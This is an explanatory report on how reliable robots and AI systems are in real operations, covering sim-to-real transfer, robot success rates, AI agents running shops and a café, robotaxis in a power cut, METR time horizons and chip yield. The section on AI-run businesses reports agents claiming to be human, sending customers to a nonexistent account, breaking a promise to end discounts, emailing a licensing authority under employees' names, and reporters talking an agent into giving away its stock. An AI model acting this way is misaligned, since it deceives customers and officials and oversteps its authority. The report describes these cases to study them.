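System identification can correct a simulator's parameter values but not its equations. If the simulator treats an arm as rigid, no parameter value will make it bend. To correct such errors, engineers can train a neural network to predict the difference between the simulator's output and the real robot's movement, then add this correction to the simulator at every step. Researchers have used this method to add missing air forces to simulations of fast drones and to improve a model of a soft, air-powered arm. Others correct the commands instead, using a network to predict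 which command will make the real robot move as intended in simulation. A learned correction depends on the recordings used to train it, so one trained on slow flights may be badly wrong at racing speed.

Engineers can also build a simulated room from photographs or video of a real one. This reproduces shapes and appearances well, but the images don't show how a cupboard door moves unless someone opens it during the recording.

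### Training a policy to cope

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings rather than trying to make them accurate. Engineers choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, weight, lighting or sensor delay. At the start of each practice run, the program draws a new value from every range, so the policy has to learn behaviour that works across all of them. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick things out of clutter.

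This method can address errors in almost any property that engineers think to vary, but it can also make a policy overcautious. Suppose a robot trains on jars that need anywhere from 5 to 15 newtons of grip. A policy that reacts only to the latest camera image has to use 15 newtons every time. A policy with memory can start with a gentle grip, detect that the jar is slipping and add force.

Some methods train this kind of adaptation directly. In rapid motor adaptation, for example, one network receives the true friction, load and other hidden quantities during training and condenses them into a few numbers that the walking policy uses. A second network learns to estimate those numbers from the robot's recent movements. On the real robot, the second network replaces the first and keeps updating its estimate as the ground or load changes. This helps with changes nobody could measure in advance,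 such as a joint that has loosened since training.

Training on simulated and real data together works best against errors in what the robot sees. Engineers collect a limited number of real demonstrations, generate many more in simulation and train one policy on the mixture. The real data include the reflections and camera faults that the simulator leaves out, and the simulated data add variety. One version of this method gives less weight to simulated data that differ from the real recordings.

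Engineers can also choose a robot that is easier to simulate. Depth images usually transfer better than colour images, and soft joints absorb small positioning errors. Moving slowly makes delays and vibration matter less, but the robot gets less work done.

### When does domain randomisation work?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, studied what this method can guarantee. They treat the simulator as a set of environments, one for each combination of settings, and assume that the real world is one of them. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward across the set. They measure how far this policy *π* falls short in the real world:

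Gap(*π*) = *V*(best) − *V*(*π*)

Here *V*(best) is the expected total reward of the best possible policy for the real environment, and *V*(*π*) is the expected total reward of the transferred policy there. Unlike the performance gap, this gap is large for a policy that fails everywhere. If the reward is at most one point per step, the gap over *H* steps can't exceed *H* points.

| Simulated set | Size of the gap |
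|---|---|
| *M* environments, all distinguishable | At most *O*(*DM*³ log(*MH*) log²(*SMH*/*δ*)/*δ*⁴) |
| *M* environments, some perhaps nearly identical | At most *O*(*D*√(*M*³*H* log(*MH*))) |
| Environments where some mistakes are permanent | Proportional to *H* in some cases |

*S* is the number of states. *D* is an upper bound on the expected number of steps to get from any state to any other, so it measures how quickly the robot can recover from a mistake. Any two distinguishable environments respond differently to at least one action, and *δ* is the smallest such difference.

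In the first case the gap hardly grows with the length of the task, because the robot can work out which environment it is in and act accordingly. In the second it grows roughly with the square root of *H*. Over a task 100 times longer, the robot loses about ten times as many points in total, so its average loss per step falls to about a tenth. Chen and Hu's group also proved that no policy can avoid square-root growth in the worst case.

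The proof uses a simple strategy that first gathers information and then acts on it. Suppose this strategy loses at most *C* points in any of the *M* environments. The trained policy has the best average, so its losses across all the environments total at most *M* × *C*. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real environment is also at most *M* × *C*.

Memory is essential to this result. Suppose a robot may be on ice or gravel, and each step earns one point with the right stride and half a point with the wrong one. A policy without memory that always uses the gravel stride loses 500 points over 1,000 steps on ice. A policy that tests the ground for ten steps, remembers the result and then uses the right stride loses about five points.

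The robot also has to survive the test. If the wrong stride breaks a leg, the robot learns which surface it is on too late to use the information. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot can always recover.

Wide ranges also weaken the theoretical guarantee. When settings vary continuously, the limit on the gap involves dividing by the probability that a random draw lands close to reality. If ten independent settings each have a 10% chance of being close enough, all ten are close once in ten billion draws, and the guarantee is worthless. Robots trained with many random settings often work anyway, probably because most of the settings have little effect on the task. But like the simulation lemma, the theory doesn't cover faults that the simulator leaves out.

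### The cube and the racecourse

OpenAI's robot hand showed that domain randomisation was powerful but far from reliable. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how a policy trained in simulation turned the cube's faces with a single physical robot hand. A conventional algorithm worked out the solution, so the policy only had to carry out a correct plan.

Policies trained with ranges of simulation settings chosen by hand failed to transfer. OpenAI got better results by starting with narrow ranges and widening them automatically as the policy succeeded. The hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles required the robot hand to make 26 quarter turns and flip the cube 17 times, for a total of 43 movements in a row. The hand completed all 43 in two of ten trials and at least the first 22 in six. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one movement.

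If the movements were independent, these results imply that each succeeded about 96–98% of the time. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since two successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Even so, the hand clearly failed often at a task whose solution was already known.

Swift, a 2023 racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its designers trained it in simulation, flew it on the real course and used those flights to correct the simulator before training it further. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower. Swift had no training in recovering from a crash, and it relied on the course looking much as it had before. A drone at racing speed has little chance to undo a mistake, so Swift's success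 shows that accurate modelling can achieve a lot even where the theory of domain randomisation offers no guarantee.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

A simulator can be useful even if its scores are wrong. One that overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points has a performance gap of 20 points, but it still ranks the policies correctly. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the correlation between simulated and real scores across several policies. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, while a correlation near 0 means that improvements in simulation are little help in predicting how the real robot will perform.

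Kadian and colleagues, who proposed this measure, built a virtual copy of a laboratory and tested nine navigation programs in both the real and virtual versions. The correlation between simulated and real success was at first 0.18, largely because simulated robots could slide along walls that would have stopped a real robot, and the programs had learned to exploit this. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.84.

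Simulated tests are also much easier to run in large numbers. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that used 47,000 simulated trials and 1,800 real ones. In that comparison, a model trained on broad data and then adapted to a task did at least as well as a specialist model on nearly all tasks.

### Moving around and handling things

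Rivière and Denain's review of robots in early 2026 found that robots that mainly move around were already in commercial use, delivering food in several cities, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure. Most robots that had to assemble or manipulate objects were still in the laboratory, with some exceptions in carefully controlled settings.

| Task | Reported success | Conditions |
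|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse goods | Over 99%, perhaps 99.9%, according to roboticists | Simple task in a space designed around the robot |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99%, according to the manufacturer CATL | One factory task, at human speed |
| Sorting packages | About 95%, according to the robot maker Figure | One-hour demonstration, about four times slower than a worker |
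| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About five times slower than a person |
| "Robot Olympics" tasks, such as unlocking a door | About 52% on average | Training on the specific tasks |

Walking suits simulation because much of what the simulator has to get right is the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. Feet also touch the ground in fairly simple ways, and a robot that slips can often take another step. A robot that handles objects, by contrast, keeps encountering new shapes, weights and materials, and cloth and cables change shape when it touches them.

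The humanoid robots made by Figure, a Californian company, reflect this difference. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the controller that keeps the robot balanced and moving naturally was trained in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. For household skills, Figure has relied more on recordings of real behaviour. But simulation has also helped robots learn to assemble parts and manipulate objects with their fingers.

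Demonstrations can make robots look better at handling objects than they are. Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, but The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts. A robot that succeeded at each action 95% of the time would complete all 61 about once in 23 attempts, so a video of one success doesn't show that a robot is reliable. A success rate is more informative, but it depends on the test. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports Generalist's claim that its model had reached "production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills. Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a skill will transfer to new objects or places unless someone has tested it there.

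### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested whether robots running its Helix 2.5 model could tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company had collected no data in those homes, and the data used to teach the tasks did not include those toys, towels or bedding. However, the robots had learned the same three chores elsewhere, and each chore had its own version of the model.

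The rules were fairly strict. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure set them before the trials and had the results judged blind. A robot had to finish the whole chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and the corners of a folded towel had to lie within an inch of each other.

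Figure also tested policies with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without the earlier training on Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) reproduces the company's counts, with 140 trials for each chore and version. Overall success rose from 35 of 420 trials (8%) without the Index training to 237 (56%) with it. Figure's own text gives 9% rather than 8%.

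| Chore | Whole chore, without Index | Whole chore, with Index | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying 13–15 toys | 5% | 40% | 81% → 94% |
| Folding four towels | 9% | 62% | 54% → 89% |
| Making a bed | 11% | 67% | 58% → 91% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes 14 toys, treats making a bed as placing two pillows and two corners of a duvet, and assumes that items succeed independently. It suggests that tidying had the lowest success rate because it had the most steps, and that the robots were more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel. The improvement also looks smaller per item, since cutting failures per toy from 19% to 6% could produce an eightfold rise in completed chores.

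These are company figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. Their denial seems too strong if Figure's counts are accurate, because the robots finished chores in homes they had never seen. But the test provides little evidence about other chores, or about homes that differ much from those in the Bay Area.

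The results also fall well short of what a household would want. If the three chores succeeded or failed independently, a robot would finish all three about 17% of the time. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that handled laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. The company 1X is already taking orders for a home robot at that price. Owners can schedule a human expert to remotely supervise tasks the robot can't yet manage alone, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

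### What does a factory shift need?

A factory can remove much of the variation that makes homes difficult. In 2025 Figure's previous robot, Figure 02, worked in a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW says the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

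Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, describes daily ten-hour shifts over 11 months. That period contains around 230 working days, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts. The robot must have run shorter shifts for part of the pilot, missed some days or spent much of its time idle.

The totals work out to 72 parts an hour, or 720 in a ten-hour shift. The table shows the effect of different success rates at that pace, assuming a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure.

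| Parts placed correctly | Failures per shift | Worker's time per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36 | 72 minutes |
| 99% | 7 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.7 | 1.4 minutes |

A success rate of 99% may be good enough if a worker is nearby and a failure does no damage. Amazon's Vulcan robot, which picks and stores warehouse goods, calls for human help in the rare cases it can't handle. But if each failure stopped the whole production line, even 99.9% might be too low. To get through nine shifts in ten without a failure, a robot on that line could misplace only about one part in 6,800. A misplaced part that nobody notices could be worse than a stoppage, because the plant might weld it into a car.

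Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people at the tasks they reviewed, although a robot that works 20 hours a day makes up for some of this. Most industrial robots avoid the problem by repeating scripted movements in places built for them. Five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported by Market Business News. Only a small fraction of them are autonomous.

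### Why do robots still fail?

Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a success rate does not show why the failures happened. Figure's home trials partly explain them by comparing two versions of a model that had the same training on the chores and were tested under the same conditions. The version without Index failed in 92% of trials and the version with it failed in 44%, so more training on human behaviour prevented about half of the failures without any change to the robot's body. Unfamiliar objects and rooms probably explain many of the remaining failures, though weak hands or poor sensors could also contribute.

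Simulator errors are a less likely explanation for the home failures. Figure's comparison concerned recordings of human behaviour, and the chores came from separate task data. If those recordings lack some situation, a more accurate physics engine won't necessarily help. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, likewise identifies performance in new settings and with new objects as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity, in *π0.5* (2025). Rivière and Denain reach a similar conclusion from their wider review.

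A factory robot that repeats one task encounters fewer unfamiliar situations, but its parts have more opportunities to wear out. Once engineers have simplified the surroundings and the policy works, a larger share of the remaining failures should come from the machine itself. Sacra reports that the main lesson about reliability from the BMW pilot concerned the electronics in the robot's forearm and wrist. This fits the pattern, although it is a second-hand account of one robot model.

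BMW's next project with Figure will bring back some of the variation. According to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*, BMW announced in June 2026 that the newer Figure 03 would work at Spartanburg on components that arrive unsorted. The robot has to pick them out and place them on carts in the order needed for assembly.

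## What happens when AI systems run real operations today?

The robot in BMW's plant did one task and people decided everything else, but some AI systems have more responsibility. Some have managed small businesses for months, and others drive taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When such an operation goes wrong, the cause may be a physical contingency, such as a power cut, or an error of judgement, meaning that the AI had the information for a better decision or could easily have got it. A more capable model may make fewer errors of judgement, but it can't prevent a power cut.

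### A shop in an office

In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and answered customers by text message. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler.

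The shop lost money, mainly through errors of judgement. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

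For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added more machines, including in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes checking procedures as one of the most useful changes. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer, and its stock list showed what each item had cost. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence.

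Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent that had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so using the manager as a check was prone to common-cause failure. For example, both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

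People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and approved purchases. They also had to step in when customers tried to trick the agents. Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom as a further test. Reporters there persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude models, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna found contractors to prepare the shop, chose the stock and interviewed job applicants. It hired two people to do the physical work because, as Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie.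 Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) points out, it could not unlock the door, fill shelves or stop a thief.

Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. Mistakes in the work schedule closed the shop for several days.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that about $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left by September. The shop's sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. But five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, so even a good manager would have needed strong sales to break even.

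Luna estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to cover its costs, Bloomberg reported. Rent is about $250 of that, and one clerk working eight hours at $23 an hour costs $184. That leaves about $66 for stock, electricity and the AI model. If the $500 referred to sales rather than profit on the goods sold, it was almost certainly too low.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month. The agent there, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini model and started with a budget of more than $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits and advertised for staff.

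Mona was worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that it placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery fees. More seriously, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing authority under the names of Andon Labs employees.

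The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks. But Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Curiosity may explain some of the early sales. *On Running a Real Business*, which presents Luna's answers to its critics, concedes that some people visited the San Francisco shop out of curiosity.

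These losses are weak evidence about AI managers in general. Many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs did not open a second shop under a human manager for comparison. Its founders also told Observer that they wanted to learn what the AI could and could not handle, not to earn retail profits.

### Errors of judgement and bad luck

Most of the failures that people have reported from these businesses were errors of judgement, and someone nearby usually had the missing information.

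| What happened | Main cause | Where the missing information was |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold at a loss | Judgement | In the suppliers' prices |
| Eggs bought for a café with no stove | Judgement | With the baristas |
| Shop closed for days | Judgement | In the AI's own schedule |
| Fresh tomatoes spoiled | Physical contingency, then a poor remedy | Partly with the baristas |
| Worker repeatedly late | Physical contingency, then a slow response | In a policy the AI had written |

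The late worker shows how the two causes can combine. No manager can ensure that an employee arrives on time, but a manager can respond to repeated lateness. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to review its policies. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after a further prompt. Human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

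Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the main causes of Luna's mistakes, because information drops out of the limited amount of text the model can work with at once. A newer model did not immediately fix Luna's leniency. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded this as "no issue".

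Physical problems are common in a shop, but the clerks deal with many small ones before the AI learns of them, and sometimes they correct the AI by ignoring it. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that he sometimes skipped Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. An AI that controlled a robot instead of messaging a clerk might have tried to pull the cover off.

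The reports are also skewed towards funny mistakes, because a journalist is more likely to write about 6,000 napkins than about a barista getting a broken fridge repaired.

### Dark traffic lights

Robotaxis have no staff on board, so they face physical contingencies more directly. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some driverless cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at or in intersections and made the traffic jams worse. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

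Waymo later said that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the cars waited where they were.

Such a queue can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On a normal day, 500 cars make one request an hour each, well within that capacity. During a power cut, the cars drive as well as before, but each meets 30 dark traffic lights an hour and asks for help at one in ten of them, on top of its usual one request. The fleet now makes 2,000 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 800 an hour. After half an hour, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about 20 minutes to reach a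 worker.

The remote workers were a shared backup, and one event made cars across the whole fleet need them at once. Spare helicopters have the same weakness if they all have to fly through one dust cloud. A test with one car and one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem. Waymo said the confirmation requests were a precaution from its early days, when it had fewer cars. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross intersections more decisively, and to improve its emergency procedures. These changes should help in the next power cut, but if cars ask for help less often, remote workers will have fewer chances to correct wrong decisions.

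Other Waymo failures were closer to errors of judgement. In May 2025 the company recalled about 1,200 cars for a software update after some had hit gates and chains at low speed. In December it issued another recall because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that this continued after Waymo first tried to fix it.

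A fleet can correct errors of this kind faster than human drivers can, because one update reaches every car. But for the same reason, every car can have the same fault. If a thousand human drivers meet an unfamiliar situation, they will probably make different mistakes, and some will get it right.

### How long a task can an AI complete?

The shops and taxis show how AI systems fail but don't give a general measure of reliability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a widely used measure for software work called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A task that would take a programmer a day counts as a day long, even if the model finishes it in 20 minutes.

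To find the horizon, METR's researchers time people on a range of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to the results:

*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. A larger *β* means the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. In 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound because METR has too few long tasks to measure much beyond it.

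Ord's half-life model, with its constant failure rate, gives a simpler curve in which success halves with every additional *h*:

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of all 32-hour tasks. The longest task it would complete with success rate *p* takes *h* × log₂(1/*p*) hours, where *h* is the horizon in hours. That is about 5 hours (16 × 0.322) for an 80% success rate and about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours) for 99%.

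The measured 80% horizon is about 3 hours, so the model did worse on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. The mismatch may be larger, because the measured 50% horizon is a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours, Ord's formula would predict an 80% horizon of nearly 8 hours.

Of the three curves in the table, the last two pass through both measured points, assuming a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The second curve assumes the failure rate falls steadily as a task goes on, as Ord now thinks likely.

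| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |

All the figures for 99% are extrapolations, and they differ by a factor of seven. Measuring that level directly would require a test with almost no faulty tasks. If one task in 50 had faulty instructions or scoring that rejected correct answers, no model could score 99%, however reliable it was.

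As Zhao argued, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look the same as a falling failure rate, but they affect users differently. If failures are spread evenly over all tasks, a second attempt will often succeed. If the model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, retrying rarely helps, but users can learn which tasks to give it.

Ord's model also fits ongoing work poorly. A manager's 160-hour month is ten times the 16-hour horizon, so the formula gives an AI about one chance in 1,000 of getting through it. Yet Luna and Mona have run businesses for months. A software test counts a task as failed if the final result is wrong, but a café can buy 120 useless eggs and still open the next morning. For such a business, how much each mistake costs and how soon someone notices it matter more than the chance of a month with no mistakes.

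### From software to physical work

A software time horizon may overstate how well an AI would do in physical work. In software work, most of what the model needs to know is in files it can read. It can run a program, see an error message within seconds and restore the previous version if a change goes wrong. Mistakes in physical work are often harder to undo. For example, a supplier may refuse to take back food.

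Physical contingencies also limit the benefit of a better model. Suppose an AI makes the right decisions on 99% of jobs, but 5% of jobs fail because of a breakdown or a late delivery that nobody has prepared for. If the two causes of failure are independent, 94% of jobs succeed. A model that makes the right decisions on 99.9% of jobs raises this only to 94.9%. Spare parts and an extra day in the schedule would help more, although an AI that plans well might arrange these itself.

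Software tests can also understate what an AI could do in a physical business. METR's tasks vary widely, and the model has to finish each one without help from colleagues who know the work. A shop or taxi company repeats similar tasks thousands of times, so its engineers can find and fix the most common failures. Its managers can divide a long job into short parts and have someone check each one. Waymo's cars have driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver and, by the company's own figures, had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. But the cars use specialised software, and Waymo chooses where they operate.

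For a continuing operation, recording how often people have to step in, why, and how long each problem can wait would be more informative. A wrong napkin order can wait until morning, but a self-driving car stopped in the middle of an intersection needs help within a minute or two. In a power cut, hundreds of other cars may need help at the same time.

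## Why does it take so long to make a new product in quantity?

A working prototype shows that a design works once. To sell a million copies, a company needs a process that works nearly every time, with ordinary batches of material and ordinary wear on the machines. The ramp is the period in which a new production line goes from first output to its planned volume and yield (the share of units that work). Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, mentions one chip whose yield rose 14-fold over two years and another product whose yield stayed near zero for several months.

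The problem is easy to see in chip plants because they test every chip they make. Most of their costs are fixed, so doubling the yield nearly halves the cost of each working chip.

### From defects to yield

A plant prints many identical chips on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and later cuts them apart. A speck of dust or a pinhole in an insulating layer can ruin a chip. The simplest yield formula, which Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, calls the Poisson model, assumes that such defects land at random, independently of one another, and that a single defect is fatal:

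*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

Here *Y* is the yield, *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of defects per unit area. The product *AD* is the average number of defects per chip, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² chip yields 61%. A 6 cm² chip is like six 1 cm² chips that all have to work, so its yield is 0.61⁶, or 5%. This is one reason manufacturers assemble some large processors from several smaller chips.

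Real defects tend to cluster because one cause can produce many of them. A scratch crosses neighbouring chips, and a dirty machine sheds particles on only some wafers. Clustering raises the yield for a given number of defects. Suppose 100 defects land on a wafer with 100 chips. If they land independently, about 37 chips have no defects. If they land in 20 clumps of five, and each clump hits only one chip, about 82 chips have none.

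Later formulas therefore let the defect density vary from place to place. They differ in how much it varies. The most flexible one, the negative binomial formula, has a cluster parameter *α*:

*Y* = (1 + *AD*/*α*)^(−*α*)

A small *α* means strong clustering, and as *α* grows, the formula approaches the Poisson result. According to Semiconductor Digest, the American chip industry adopted this formula in its 1997 technology roadmap.

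| Defects per cm² | Chip area | Poisson | Negative binomial, *α* = 2 | Negative binomial, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 cm² | 61% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6 cm² | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1 cm² | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 6 cm² | 55% | 59% | 63% |

The choice of formula matters little for small chips or processes with few defects, but a planner who used the Poisson formula for a large chip on a process with many defects could underestimate the yield fivefold.

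*Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* tested a model of defect clustering on 77,000 IBM microprocessors. Chips that passed their first test were more likely to fail early if they came from a part of the wafer with many faulty chips, so a manufacturer can sort the chips that pass by how many of their neighbours are faulty.

Some losses follow a pattern, such as a ring of dead chips where a coating is uneven near the wafer's edge. In Leachman's example, a group of 755 wafers had an average yield of 43%. He estimates that the yield would have been 52% with random defects alone, and that patterned losses lowered it to 43%. Engineers can usually fix patterned losses faster than random defects because the pattern helps them find the cause, while reducing random defects requires a cleaner process.

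### A thousand chances to fail

A modern chip goes through roughly a thousand processing steps. If 99.9% of the chips survive each step, only 37% survive all of them, but raising the survival rate to 99.99% per step raises that figure to 90%.

Making one of those thousand steps perfect would raise the yield by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. In practice a few difficult steps cause a disproportionate share of the losses, so engineers can gain a lot early in a ramp by fixing them. After that they have to make many small improvements. Bohn found that most improvements after a product's first year raised the yield by between 0.5% and 3%. He estimated that even one percentage point on a single product was worth between $250,000 and $2.5 million a year.

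### Why engineers miss real improvements

The trouble with a small improvement is that it's hard to see. Wafers move through a plant in batches, usually of 25 or 50, and yield varies from batch to batch even when nobody has changed anything. To find out whether a new recipe helps, engineers have to compare enough batches for the random variation to average out. A common statistical rule gives the number of batches needed with each recipe:

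*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation between batches, a measure of the noise, and *δ* is the improvement the engineers hope to detect. With this many batches, they have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of size *δ* and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the new recipe makes no difference.

If yield typically varies by five percentage points between batches, detecting a gain of one point takes 400 batches with the old recipe and 400 with the new one. A factory that starts 20 batches a week would need 40 weeks. If the engineers first cut the variation to two points, they need only 64 batches with each recipe, which takes between six and seven weeks.

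Bohn measured how much this matters in five plants. He obtained the yield of every wafer in selected production batches and used these records to simulate a standard experiment thousands of times for each plant. In this experiment, engineers split one batch at the step they want to change, give 12 wafers the new treatment and 12 the old one, and adopt whichever does better on average. Splitting the batch removes the differences between batches but not those between wafers in the same batch.

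| True improvement in yield | Chance of missing it, least noisy plant | Chance of missing it, noisiest plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 47% |
| 3% | 19% | 41% |
| 10% | 3% | 23% |

These improvements are relative, so a 3% gain takes a yield of 50% to 51.5%. For a 1% gain, most of the plants did little better than a coin toss, which would miss half of all improvements. The plants would have needed between about 40 and 630 batches to be 90% sure of choosing correctly when the gain was 1%. Even the 148 batches needed in one of the less noisy cases would have taken about seven weeks of production.

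The data come from only five plants and are more than 30 years old, but they probably understate the noise at the time. One engineer chose batches in which unusually many wafers had survived, and Bohn left out a stretch of production that looked abnormal. Real experiments also need special handling, and one of Bohn's informants guessed that plants processed up to a third of experimental batches incorrectly.

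Noise does the most harm early in a ramp, when engineers have the most to learn. Bohn therefore suggests reducing variation first, even if that lowers the average yield somewhat. As the noise falls, improvements become easier to find. But engineers tend to find the biggest improvements first, so the remaining ones are smaller and the search eventually gets harder again.

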